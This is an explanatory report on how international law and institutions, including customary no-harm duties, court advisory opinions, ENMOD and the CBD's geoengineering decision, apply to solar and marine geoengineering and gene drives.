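# Who governs geoengineering and gene drives: existing mandates, proposed institutions, and the comparison with AI

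## Why can one country not govern these technologies alone?

Geoengineering is the deliberate, large-scale alteration of natural systems to counter climate change. Its most discussed branch, solar geoengineering (also called solar radiation modification, or SRM), would cool the Earth by reflecting a little sunlight back to space. Marine geoengineering alters the sea, for instance by adding iron to feed plankton that absorb carbon. A gene drive is a genetic element that passes to more than half of an organism's offspring, so it can spread through a wild population, such as the mosquitoes that transmit malaria. All of these technologies raise the same problem for governments, because one country, or in some cases one company, could start using them and change conditions for many others.

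A government can license or forbid what people do on its own territory, but it has no control over particles or mosquitoes that arrive from elsewhere. A national ban may also just move the activity to another country. According to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026), the start-up that had launched sulfur balloons in Mexico carried on in Nevada and California after Mexico announced a ban in 2023.

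### Particles in the stratosphere

In stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft or balloons would release reflective particles, or a gas that turns into them, in the stratosphere, the dry and stable layer of air above the weather. Most studies assume the gas would be sulfur dioxide, which forms tiny droplets of sulfuric acid there. The idea came from volcanoes. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* notes that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put large amounts of aerosols into the stratosphere and slightly cooled the planet. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Solar Radiation Modification* (2025) puts the release height at roughly 25 kilometres and the cost of one degree of cooling at as little as $20 billion. The cost would recur because the particles sink and have to be replaced every year. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable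 Energy Systems* (2025) uses an estimate that cooling the planet by about 2°C would take 20 million tonnes of sulfur compounds.

Stratospheric particles cannot cool one country without also affecting its neighbours, because they stay up long enough to spread. Rain washes sulfur out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere has no rain and little vertical mixing, so particles can remain there for a year or more. Winds carry them around the globe within weeks, roughly along their line of latitude, while a slower circulation moves air from the tropics towards the poles. A release near the equator therefore spreads over both hemispheres, while a release at high latitude stays mostly in its own hemisphere, which still includes dozens of countries.

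The effects would also differ between neighbouring countries. The particles scatter sunlight, but they also absorb some radiation and warm the stratosphere, which suppresses rainfall below even before the surface cools. *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025), which studies that effect in the tropics, also cites the UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, for the view that large regional anomalies would probably remain even if injection offset global warming on average. Poulin summarises a long-running comparison of climate models, which similarly found that SRM could hold temperature steady while carbon dioxide rose, but that average rainfall would fall. How much any given region would gain or lose is far less certain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board doubts that computer models can predict the effects accurately, and only some form of outdoor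 deployment would reveal all of them.

Stopping geoengineering would also affect other countries. If aerosols were keeping the world 1°C cooler than its greenhouse gases would otherwise make it, and the flights stopped, the particles would settle out within one to two years, while the carbon dioxide would stay for centuries. The masked warming would return within about a decade, much of it in the first few years, whereas ordinary climate change would have taken several decades to produce it. Researchers call this termination shock. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026), an economic model of the risk, treats the masked warming as a debt and assumes that doubling it would more than double the damage from a stop. It also makes the pessimistic assumption that nobody ever resumes the injections. A second country with suitable aircraft would have some months to take over, because the particles take a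 year or more to fall. Even so, whoever starts a large programme commits other countries and later governments to keeping it going or winding it down slowly.

Because the price is low, economists worry about a "free driver", an actor that can impose its preferred level of cooling on everyone else. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) features a researcher who thinks rogue players are unlikely to take control of the climate. If so, geoengineering is more likely to be deployed by a major state or a group of states, which would be harder for any international body to restrain.

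### Iron and alkalinity in the sea

Plankton take up carbon dioxide as they grow, and when they die some of that carbon sinks. In large parts of the ocean, especially around Antarctica, the water has plenty of nitrogen and phosphorus but too little iron for much growth. Ocean fertilisation would supply the iron from a ship. The plankton then bloom and remove dissolved carbon dioxide from the surface water, which absorbs more from the air. Scientists mainly dispute how much carbon reaches the deep ocean and how long it stays there. A newer method adds alkaline substances, such as ground minerals, which turn dissolved carbon dioxide into bicarbonate so the water can absorb more.

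In ocean fertilization, currents carry the added material, the plankton and the altered water across maritime boundaries. The bloom also consumes nitrogen and phosphorus that would otherwise have fed plankton, and eventually fish, elsewhere, so a fishery far downstream could lose fish even if no iron reaches it. Decaying blooms use up oxygen. Much of the suitable water is in the high seas, which no state governs.

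Spraying sea salt to brighten low clouds also happens at sea, but it counts as solar geoengineering because it cools by reflecting sunlight. The particles fall out of the air within days, so their direct effect is more local than that of stratospheric aerosols.

### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally carries two copies of each gene and passes one at random to each offspring. A gene drive built with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place, makes offspring more likely to inherit the drive. In an animal with one drive copy and one ordinary copy, the drive cuts the ordinary copy in the cells that make eggs or sperm. The cell repairs the break using the chromosome carrying the drive as a template, so both chromosomes end up with the drive. Researchers use drives either to alter a population, for instance by making mosquitoes unable to carry malaria, or to suppress it, for instance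 by making females infertile.

The arithmetic is short. Let q be the share of all copies of the gene that are drive copies, and let c be the conversion rate, the fraction of ordinary copies that the drive converts in animals carrying one of each. If mating is random, a share q² of the animals carry two drive copies and a share 2q(1−q) carry one. Animals with two copies pass on the drive always. Animals with one copy pass it on with probability (1+c)/2 instead of 1/2. The share in the next generation, q', is therefore

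q' = q² + 2q(1−q)·(1+c)/2 = q + c·q(1−q).

With c = 0 this reduces to q' = q, and an ordinary gene that starts at 1% stays at 1%. With c = 0.95 and the same start, the drive passes one half in the seventh generation:

| Generation | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive share (%) | 1.0 | 1.9 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 13.5 | 24.6 | 42.2 | 65.4 | 86.9 | 97.7 |

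The yellow fever mosquito can go through about 16 generations a year in ideal conditions, so seven generations would take about five months. Real drives are slower. *Performance of two low-threshold population replacement gene drives in cage populations* (2025) includes simulated releases of two drives in that species. The less efficient one needed roughly 730 to 1,450 days, about twice as long as the other.

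The formula leaves out fitness and resistance. Carriers of a drive may live shorter lives or leave fewer young. While the drive is rare, nearly all carriers have a single copy. If each leaves f times as many offspring as an animal without the drive, the number of drive copies multiplies by f(1+c) every generation, and the drive spreads as long as f(1+c) exceeds 1. At c = 0.95, the drive would still spread if carriers lost almost half their fitness. Resistance arises because the cell sometimes repairs the cut by joining the loose ends, which usually changes the target sequence so that the drive can no longer cut it. These resistant copies accumulate, and natural selection favours them if the drive reduces its carriers' fitness.

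Some scientists had suggested that resistance might keep an escaped drive from spreading. *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive* (Noble, Adlam and colleagues, 2018) tested that idea with simulations that included both resistance and chance. The team simulated releasing a few drive carriers into a wild population of 500, with a conversion rate of 0.5 and a 10% fitness cost. Resistance stopped the drive from taking over completely, but releasing ten animals made an invasion nearly certain. When the team linked five populations of 100 animals each, an average of one migrant every two generations virtually guaranteed that the drive would reach a second population. Chance plays a larger role in mosquitoes because they lay many eggs at once, and the team estimated that releasing about seven mosquitoes is equivalent to releasing one animal in the basic model. That raises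 the number needed from ten to about seventy, which would still be a small accidental release. These results apply to drives that alter a population, since a drive that suppresses one may kill off its local hosts before it can spread elsewhere.

Later work complicates this picture but does not overturn it. A drive that starts from a single animal can still disappear by chance, which *Evaluating the probability of CRISPR‐based gene drive contaminating another species* (2020) includes in its estimates. *Demographic feedbacks can hamper the spatial spread of a gene drive* (2021) describes how a suppression drive can slow its own spread. As it reduces numbers behind the front, wild animals move in from more crowded areas and hinder its advance. In *Stochastic dynamics at the back of a gene drive eradication wave* (2025), wild animals can recolonise cleared areas, and are more likely to do so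 when the drive harms its carriers. Resistance seems better at stopping a drive from achieving its purpose than at stopping it from spreading. In the simulations in *Modelling the suppression of a malaria vector using a CRISPR-Cas9 gene drive* (2020), a drive spread and cut mosquito numbers before a resistant gene, initially present at one in a hundred million, displaced it and the population recovered. Cage experiments in *Engineering resilient gene drives for sustainable malaria control* (2026) had a similar result with partial resistance, as the drive spread but did not eliminate the mosquitoes.

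Animals carrying a gene drive can cross a border by flying, riding the wind or stowing away on a ship. Neighbouring countries may also want opposite outcomes. New Zealand has a programme to eliminate its possums, rats and stoats by 2050, but the possums came from Australia, where the same species is native and protected. *Conservation demands safe gene drive* (Esvelt and Gemmell, 2017) cited New Zealand's reported interest in gene drives as a reason for international discussion.

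Engineers have looked for ways to confine a drive or stop it after release. A threshold-dependent drive spreads only if it starts above a critical frequency, so it should die out if only a few carriers stray into a new area. But Backus and Delborne (2019), in *Threshold Dependent Gene Drives in the Wild*, warn that such a drive can seem safe but prove highly risky if managers ignore uncertainty about local ecology. *Anti-CRISPR Anopheles mosquitoes inhibit gene drive spread under challenging behavioural conditions* (2024) reports that mosquitoes carrying an antidote held back a drive in large cages, though this may not hold in the wild. Girardin, Calvez and Débarre (2018), in *Catch me if you can*, proved for their model that when drive carriers keep more than half of normal fitness, the antidote cannot eliminate the drive, and both keep spreading.

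### How far each has come by late 2026

Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering at a scale that could affect the climate. Poulin reports that the balloon start-up had released about a tenth of a tonne of sulfur dioxide by 2025, and SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* lists a second company that appears to have run outdoor tests without disclosing details. The UN Scientific Advisory Board expects large-scale deployment to be technically feasible in under ten years, but *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) concludes that nobody yet knows whether anyone could use it responsibly. The field is still growing. Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) reports that more than 250 people met in Reykjavik in October 2026 and remained deeply divided over money, governance and deployment. Scientists have also carried out about a dozen small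 iron experiments at sea since the 1990s, and trials of added alkalinity have begun.

Target Malaria's *Inside the science* (2026) states that all studies of gene drive mosquitoes take place in contained laboratories in Europe and the United States, with none in Africa. This is consistent with Duncan's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa*, which reports that scientists in Tanzania have made a malaria-blocking strain that could work with a drive. The Nation headline *Gene drive mosquitoes set for 2029 release to fight malaria* gives a target date for East Africa, but the Tanzanian team still faces risk assessments and regulatory review. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (2026) reports that African governments are already concerned, among other things, that modified mosquitoes might enter countries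 that never consented.

### Treaties, COP decisions and soft law

States make rules for one another in several forms. One is the treaty, a written agreement that legally binds only the states that join it, normally by ratifying it. A treaty can still require little of those states if its duties apply only "as far as possible".

Most environmental treaties set up a Conference of the Parties (COP), a regular meeting where the members make decisions. These decisions are usually not legally binding. They bind only where the treaty gives the meeting that power, as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer does for tightening agreed limits on chemicals. Other decisions record what the members have agreed, and lawyers may use them to interpret the treaty's text.

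Soft law consists of agreed texts that guide states without legally binding them. It includes most COP decisions, declarations, technical guidelines and the resolutions of the United Nations Environment Assembly (UNEA), in which all UN members discuss environmental policy. Soft law can still change conduct, since ministries and research funders often follow it. Unlike soft law, customary international law binds states, notably through the no-harm rule, which requires them to take due care that activities under their control do not seriously damage others.

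### Five questions about a mandate

A mandate is the authority that states have given an international body over a subject. In *Focusing on the gaps in the governance of solar radiation modification*, Reynolds and Ghosh write that perhaps the most relevant gap is the lack of a comprehensive framework for settling how states choose, who chooses and in which forum. Many bodies can claim some connection with geoengineering or gene drives, and five questions help to identify which of them have real authority.

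1. Does it cover the activity? Old wording can reach new inventions: a treaty on organisms made by modern biotechnology takes in a gene drive mosquito even if its drafters never thought of one. It can also stop short. A treaty on dumping at sea may apply to iron poured from a ship and have no bearing on sulfur released from an aircraft.

2. Are the states that matter members? For aerosols these are the states able to fly the missions and the states whose rainfall might change. For a gene drive they are the states that host the laboratories and all those where the species lives. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) has 196 parties, but the United States, home to much of the research on both technologies, is not among them.

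3. Is it binding? The answer depends on the form of the text and on its verbs, since "shall" and "invites" do different work. It also depends on timing, because an amendment to a treaty has no legal force until enough states have accepted it.

4. How are decisions taken? Under consensus a single determined state can block a text or water it down. Majority voting gets more decisions through, but many treaties then let the losing side opt out, and the state that opts out may be the one that others most wanted to restrain.

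5. Can the body assess, verify and enforce? Satellites would notice a large injection of aerosols, and genetic tests on trapped mosquitoes would reveal a drive. Proving harm is much harder. A drought in the year after an injection might have come anyway, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board counts this difficulty of attribution among the things that could set states against each other. It also finds no well-recognised process for establishing who is liable, so a government that blamed a failed harvest on another country's aerosols would have no obvious place to take the claim.

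## What does general international law already require?

A government that blames another country's aerosols or gene drive for damage has some law to rely on, even where no treaty names the technology. Customary international law consists of the rules that states follow because they regard them as legally binding. It applies whether or not a state has joined a particular treaty, so it also covers the United States. The most relevant part is the no-harm rule, from which international courts have derived several more specific duties.

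### The no-harm rule and due diligence

The first case concerned sulfur dioxide, the gas that most studies of stratospheric aerosol injection assume would be used. Between the world wars, fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down a valley into Washington State and damaged crops and timber. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and the Trail Smelter tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938. In 1941 it held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, provided that the damage is serious and the proof of it is clear and convincing.

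The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which hears disputes between states, reviewed the later cases in the United Nations' *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice* (2025). The rule now requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to prevent activities under its jurisdiction from significantly damaging the environment of other states or of areas that belong to no state, such as the high seas.

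This is a duty of due diligence, so a court looks at how carefully the state acted. A state that took every reasonable precaution has not broken the rule, even if harm occurs. The care expected rises with the probability and seriousness of the harm and with the state's means, so a rich country with its own climate modellers has to do more than a poor one. The duty also includes regulating private companies. If a start-up releases sulfur from balloons, its government is responsible for any failure to regulate the company, and a claimant need not prove that the government was behind the launch.

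To establish a breach, a claimant has to show that an activity carried a risk of significant harm and that the responsible state took too little care. The claimant has to prove damage and its cause only if it wants compensation.

### Assessment, notification and consultation

In 2010 the ICJ held in the Pulp Mills case that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border. Argentina had objected to large mills that Uruguay had authorised on the river between them. But the Court left the content of the assessment largely to each state's own law, so a government could assess its own aerosol programme by standards it had written itself.

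Five years later, in two joined cases between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court set out the order in which a state must act. It must first check whether its plan carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If so, it must carry out a full assessment before starting. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the countries that could be harmed and consult them in good faith on how to reduce it. For a gene drive mosquito, those would be the countries where the species lives or could spread. For stratospheric aerosols, they would be nearly every country.

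Consultation gives the other countries no veto. A state may go ahead if it has assessed its plan honestly, listened to objections and adjusted the plan where it reasonably could, provided it still meets its duty to prevent significant harm. The penalty for skipping the procedure can also be light. In Pulp Mills, the Court found that Uruguay had failed to inform Argentina as their river treaty required, but that Argentina had not proved harmful pollution. The Court held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, and the mill kept running.

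### The advisory opinions of 2024 and 2025

Two courts have recently restated these duties for climate change in advisory opinions. The opinions do not bind states, but governments and later judges treat them as authoritative readings of the law.

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea gave its opinion in May 2024, at the request of a group of small island states. It interpreted the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which the United States has not joined. It held that greenhouse gas emissions count as marine pollution because people are directly or indirectly introducing a substance into the sea with harmful effects. States must therefore use due diligence to control emissions. IISD's *ITLOS Clarifies State Obligations Under UNCLOS in Relation to Climate Change* lists impact assessments, monitoring and published reports among the resulting duties.

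Only one of the opinion's 441 paragraphs mentions marine geoengineering. Article 195 of the convention forbids states to fight pollution by moving the damage elsewhere or by turning one type of pollution into another. The tribunal wrote that marine geoengineering would break this article if it did the latter, but did not say when that would happen. Romany Webb, in Columbia Law School's *The ITLOS Advisory Opinion and Marine Geoengineering*, applies the tribunal's definition of pollution to ocean fertilisation. Fertilisation could count as pollution because it adds a substance, iron, to the sea, and the resulting bloom may harm marine life by using up nutrients.

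But Webb also points to article 192, which obliges states to protect and preserve the marine environment. The tribunal held that this duty covers harm from warming and acidification, and that it may include restoring damaged ecosystems. Added alkalinity counteracts acidification, so a state could present the same ship's cargo as pollution or as protection. Boettcher and Kim (2026) note in *Pollution or protection?* that many observers had expected the opinion to clarify the balance between protecting the ocean and using it. For marine geoengineering, the opinion left most of that clarification to other bodies, including the parties to the London Protocol on dumping at sea.

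The ICJ's opinion followed in July 2025. The UN General Assembly had asked about greenhouse gas emissions, so the Court's reasoning applies to geoengineering only by analogy, though the analogy is often close. The Court applied the no-harm rule to the climate system as a whole, rejecting some governments' argument that the rule covers only direct damage from one country to its neighbour, like the fumes from Trail. After that, it would be hard to argue that the rule doesn't cover a deliberate change to the world's climate.

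Several of the Court's more detailed findings also bear on geoengineering. States must actively seek the scientific information they need to judge a risk, and they must use a technology with prudence and caution if it brings further risks of its own. The Court notes that a measure against climate change might itself pose a risk of significant cross-border harm, and gives this as a reason for sharing information. It adds that COP decisions can help show what customary law requires, if they reflect what states do and what they believe the law to be. That could give some legal weight to non-binding decisions on geoengineering.

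The Court also held that states owe these duties to the international community as a whole. Any state may therefore challenge a breach, even if it has suffered no damage. It can demand that the conduct stop, but it cannot claim compensation for itself.

### Why the ban on hostile use leaves out peaceful use

One treaty, the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD), directly addresses deliberate changes to the environment. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 1976, after the US military had seeded clouds over Southeast Asia to make supply routes impassable. It defines environmental modification as any technique that changes the Earth, including its atmosphere, oceans and living things, by deliberately manipulating natural processes. This definition would cover stratospheric aerosols and, on its wording, gene drives.

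Members promise not to use such techniques against one another for military or other hostile purposes if the effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. Any one of the three is enough. The negotiators understood "long-lasting" to mean lasting for months, or about a season. A large aerosol programme would easily have effects on that scale.

ENMOD's ban depends on the purpose of the use. It was an arms control agreement, and its negotiators did not want to stop civilian work such as seeding clouds to bring rain to farms. Article III therefore says that the treaty does not hinder peaceful use, which it leaves to other rules of international law. A government that injects aerosols to protect its own people from heat is not acting with hostile intent, even if its programme dries out a neighbour's fields.

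ENMOD has 78 parties, including China and the United States, according to Ruddigkeit, Bruggink and Gupta (2025) in *Solar Geoengineering Governance*. They report that lawyers still disagree about what counts as peaceful use, and that some think the treaty applies only in armed conflict. They also suggest that "hostile use" could come to include some deployments if armed forces became closely involved. Even under that reading, the ban would not cover civilian programmes.

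### What does precaution require?

Due diligence is hard to apply when nobody knows how large a risk is. The usual answer is precaution. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, states facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Both sides of the geoengineering debate now use this wording. Opponents of solar geoengineering see the aerosols as the threat, while others answer that warming is also a threat and that geoengineering might be one of the cost-effective measures.

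Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues argue in the journal *Earth System Governance* that precaution rules out solar geoengineering. Their argument, as summarised in the University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026), starts from the courts' finding that precaution is part of due diligence. Precaution normally restrains an activity until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. Nobody could safely gather that evidence for solar geoengineering, because only full-scale deployment would reveal its effects on climate and ecosystems, and people would already be living with them. The researchers conclude that states should prohibit its development, outdoor experiments and deployment, but leave ordinary climate research free.

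A rough calculation supports the claim about testing. Suppose a region's yearly rainfall varies by 15% around its average (one standard deviation), and an aerosol programme lowers that average by 5%. If the years are independent, the average of n years has a standard error of 15/√n per cent. The 5% change equals two standard errors when n is 36, so detecting it would take about 36 years of data, even if scientists knew the earlier average exactly. A programme that lowered rainfall by only 0.5% would need 3,600 years. Climate models and data from many regions could shorten the wait considerably, but no small experiment could measure the effect on any one country's rain.

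The argument is weaker against small outdoor experiments. Releasing a few kilograms of particles would not show effects on regional rainfall, but it could show how the particles clump together or react with ozone, at almost no physical risk to other countries. The results might count against deployment. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, sees a role for engineered particles in building the measurement tools that any decision would need. A ban on such experiments has to rest instead on the concern that research creates funding, expertise and expectations that make deployment more likely. That political concern is serious, but Davies and Vinders (2025), in *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle, and the Search for Climate Safety*, point out that the precautionary principle traditionally deals with direct physical risks, and that more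 research is usually the precautionary response. Their article concerns EU law, where the principle is especially well developed.

The case for non-use also depends on who bears the burden of proof. *Precaution Means Non-Use* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues, 2026), a post on a working paper by the UN Environment Programme, relies on a 2025 advisory opinion in which the Inter-American Court of Human Rights reversed that burden in environmental matters. On that basis, a developer would have to prove that solar geoengineering is safe. But the ICJ declined to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*, and it was more reserved in its own 2025 opinion, describing precaution as a guide, "where applicable", to the care that states must take. The Inter-American Court interprets human rights law for the American states, and the United States has not ratified the main convention that the court applies.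 For most of the countries that could deploy aerosols, the reversed burden is therefore a proposal for what the law should be.

Opponents of a ban say it ignores the danger of warming. Weil (2022), in *Global Climate Governance in 3D*, argues against permanently ruling out any particular intervention, and cites an estimate that the chance of warming catastrophic enough to threaten civilisation could be as high as 3.5% by 2100. Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) warn that rejecting public research in advance would leave future policy-makers without knowledge they may need. Davies and Vinders find that the precautionary principle supports arguments on both sides, and conclude that it calls for a full review of the science before a decision.

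Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues reply that the precautionary principle does not allow governments to weigh one speculative risk against another, and that the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions. But their own account of the principle includes weighing the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. Warming is also hardly speculative, since the ICJ called the risk to the climate system "indisputably established". Cutting emissions would be the better answer if governments were doing it fast enough. The University of Amsterdam reports that the UN climate conference of November 2026 ended without adopting its main decision, and that warming was expected to pass 1.5°C within a few years, according to the draft text.

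Still, the danger of warming does not show that aerosols would reduce the overall danger. Anyone who wants to deploy them as a precaution needs the same evidence about regional effects that opponents say nobody can obtain safely. Precaution therefore strongly supports banning deployment for now, but gives much weaker support to banning every outdoor experiment or banning use permanently.

The balance is different for gene drives because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, most of them young children in Africa, so the harm of inaction is already measurable. Researchers can also gather more evidence in stages, first in cages and then with drives meant to stay local, although the first release of a drive that spreads from a few animals might be impossible to reverse. The Rio text refers to environmental damage, so the deaths would matter legally mainly in deciding what counts as reasonable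 care and under the human right to health. The better bed nets, drugs and vaccines work, the weaker the case for taking an irreversible step soon.

### A drought after an aerosol programme

Suppose country A starts injecting aerosols, and the next year the rains fail in country B, which loses $2 billion of crops. B's first problem is finding a court. The International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only the United Kingdom currently has a general declaration accepting it. Without a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction, or A's agreement, B may be unable to bring its case.

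If a court does hear the case, B's easiest claim is procedural. B can show that A published no serious assessment or never consulted it, without having to prove what caused the drought. The court could then declare a breach and order A to stop. But if the programme had been running for years, stopping abruptly would quickly bring back the warming it had masked, so B might do better to ask for a gradual reduction.

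Compensation requires what the ICJ calls "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the damage. In its 2025 opinion on climate change, the Court separated the question of whether warming caused an event from the question of how much of the damage a particular state must answer for. Climate science often helps with the first question, but the second is hard because every country emits. For B, the first question is harder. Only A is injecting aerosols, but it is hard to show that they caused this drought.

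Scientists would compare probabilities. Say that a drought this severe used to occur in one year out of ten, and that models put the chance at one in eight with the aerosols. The share of the present risk that comes from the programme is

1 − 0.100/0.125 = 0.20, or 20%.

A would reply that four out of five such droughts would have happened anyway. The aerosols would be more likely than not the cause only if they more than doubled the risk, to above one year in five. Models give different results for regional rainfall, so their estimates of the new risk might range from one year in twelve, which is lower than before, to one in five.

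A could also dispute the comparison. Without the aerosols, the world would now be warmer, and B's chance of such a drought might be 15%. Compared with that, the programme would have lowered B's risk to 12.5%. The ICJ has never had to decide which comparison is right, and the choice could determine the outcome of the case.

B might still recover something. The Court has accepted that damage with several causes can be compensated, and that judges may divide responsibility among those who contributed to it. A bold court might award B a fifth of its loss, or $400 million. But no international court has yet awarded damages based on a changed probability of bad weather, and a government deciding whether to start injecting aerosols would have little reason to fear being the first ordered to pay them.

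## Does any body have authority over solar geoengineering?

If the threat of paying damages later is so weak, restraint would have to come from an international body that could permit, limit or forbid solar geoengineering beforehand. Several bodies have some claim to that role. The Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) has gone furthest. In 2010 its members agreed on a text about geoengineering that campaigners describe as a global moratorium.

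### How the CBD works

Governments began signing the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) at the Rio Earth Summit in 1992, and it took effect at the end of 1993. It aims to conserve biological diversity, use it sustainably and share the benefits of genetic resources fairly. President Clinton signed it for the United States in 1993, but the Senate never approved ratification, so the country attends meetings only as an observer.

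The binding duties are in the treaty itself. Article 3 repeats the no-harm rule. Article 7 requires parties to monitor activities likely to damage biodiversity, and Article 14 requires parties to assess the impact of harmful projects beforehand. But both articles apply only "as far as possible and as appropriate", which leaves each government considerable discretion.

The COP meets every two years. A scientific advisory body prepares many of its drafts, and a secretariat in Montreal runs the daily work. The parties have never agreed on a voting rule for matters of substance, so they decide by consensus. The COP has no power to punish them. A party that accuses another of breaking the treaty can insist on conciliation, but the conciliators only propose a solution. A binding judgment requires that both sides have accepted arbitration or a court's jurisdiction.

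Solar geoengineering concerns the CBD because it would change the temperature and rainfall on which species depend. If it stopped suddenly, habitats could also warm faster than many species could move or adapt. Ruddigkeit and colleagues conclude that the CBD has a mandate to assess these effects and set guidelines, but no effective way to control the use of solar geoengineering.

### What paragraph 8(w) asks of governments

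The COP adopted decision X/33, on biodiversity and climate change, in Nagoya, Japan, in October 2010. Paragraph 8 is a list of suggestions for governments, and item (w) deals with geoengineering. Its main suggestion is that governments ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis to justify it and appropriate consideration of its risks, including its social, economic and cultural effects.

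The drafters did not designate anyone to judge when the science is adequate or whose consideration counts. A government that wanted to deploy aerosols could therefore publish its own review and announce that it had met both conditions. Item (w) also points out that the world has no effective and open system, grounded in science, for controlling geoengineering. On a natural reading, the parties meant the item as a stopgap until states created a proper regulator, which they have still not done.

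The scope is also uncertain. "May affect biodiversity" is a low threshold, since almost any change in climate affects some species. But a footnote defines geoengineering as technologies that deliberately reduce sunlight reaching the surface or increase the uptake of carbon from the air "on a large scale". The Convention on Biological Diversity kept that wording in 2012 as one of several working definitions. It is unclear whether "on a large scale" applies to both kinds of technology or only to carbon uptake. If it applies to both, the balloon start-up's launches may not count as geoengineering, because its releases by 2025 came to roughly one part in 200 million of the sulfur compounds in the estimate for 2°C of cooling.

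Small-scale scientific research is exempt, but only in "a controlled setting" and in accordance with the no-harm rule in Article 3. The researchers must need specific scientific data and must first thoroughly assess the possible environmental impacts. A laboratory clearly qualifies, but an outdoor release of a few kilograms is harder to classify. Opponents can argue that nobody controls the open stratosphere, and the scientists can reply that they control the quantity, the place and the measurements. A company that sells cooling to customers could not easily use the exemption, even for tiny releases, because its purpose is commercial.

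The legal force of item (w) depends mostly on the verb that introduces the guidance. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* shows that in paragraph 8 the COP "invites" parties and other governments to "consider the guidance below", and lets them take account of their national circumstances and priorities. The stronger verb "ensure" appears within that guidance, so governments are invited to consider ensuring that no geoengineering takes place. The COP could have used a firmer verb than "invites", such as "urges", "requests" or "decides".

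Firmer wording in the decision would have added political pressure but no legal duty, because the CBD gives its COP no general power to impose new obligations by decision. The parties would need to amend the treaty or negotiate a protocol to do that. Still, all the parties accepted the decision, so a court could use it to help decide how much care Articles 3 and 14 require of a government planning to inject aerosols. The ICJ's 2025 remarks on COP decisions support this use.

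### Is it a moratorium?

ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, calls the decision a moratorium. Academics who want a non-use agreement often call it a "de facto moratorium". *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan, 2024) describes it more mildly, as a precautionary approach that "discourages" large-scale geoengineering. Hassan followed the CBD talks for the Alliance for Just Deliberation on Solar Geoengineering (DSG), a non-governmental organisation.

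The disagreement is partly about the word "moratorium". A moratorium suspends an activity until certain conditions are met, and item (w) has that structure, but no government promised to comply with it. "Recommended moratorium" or "voluntary moratorium" would be accurate. Deployment is illegal under the CBD only if it breaches one of the treaty's binding articles, but a newspaper reader who sees "moratorium" alone will probably assume that any deployment is illegal.

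If governments treated the text as binding, that could matter more than its legal form, but there is little evidence on whether they do. In 2012 the COP invited parties to report what they had done to carry out item (w). In a 2016 decision, reproduced in InforMEA's *Climate-related geoengineering* (part of a UN database of treaty texts), it noted that "very few Parties responded". Nobody has deployed solar geoengineering since 2010, but this doesn't prove that governments were following the text, because nobody was ready to deploy it.

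Ruddigkeit and colleagues give the decision more weight because it records a consensus of all the parties on how to interpret a binding treaty. They also report that the United States did not object when other governments cited it during the negotiations on solar geoengineering at UNEA in 2019 and 2024. But those talks failed, and a state does not accept a duty by staying silent about a reference in a draft.

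### From Hyderabad to Yerevan

The parties have returned to the text several times without strengthening it. At Hyderabad in 2012, they considered where binding controls might come from, especially for activities in the atmosphere and in areas beyond national jurisdiction, including stratospheric aerosol injection. According to a press brief by the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), they had "no common understanding on where such mechanisms would be best placed", so the CBD's own members did not claim that it should be the regulator.

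In 2016 the parties reaffirmed item (w) and noted a need for more cross-disciplinary research into the effects of geoengineering on biodiversity. They reaffirmed it again at Cali in November 2024, in a decision published as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2024). According to ETC Group, the parties also reaffirmed X/33 in their separate decision on marine biodiversity.

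The Cali meeting showed how consensus limits the COP. A draft paragraph expressed deep concern about the growth of uncontrolled field experiments, but ETC Group reports that it was removed after Saudi Arabia alone objected in the final plenary. The group infers that Saudi oil interests motivated the objection. Since one government could stop 195 other parties from expressing concern, a binding prohibition would be much harder to obtain.

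Before the next meeting, civil society groups proposed strengthening the text's precautionary approach to geoengineering at the science body's October 2025 session in Panama (Fernández Pradel, 2025, in *CBD*). Parties only recalled the earlier decisions in the preamble. A Convention on Biological Diversity negotiating draft likewise reaffirmed paragraph 8 of X/33 and the Cali text in its opening lines.

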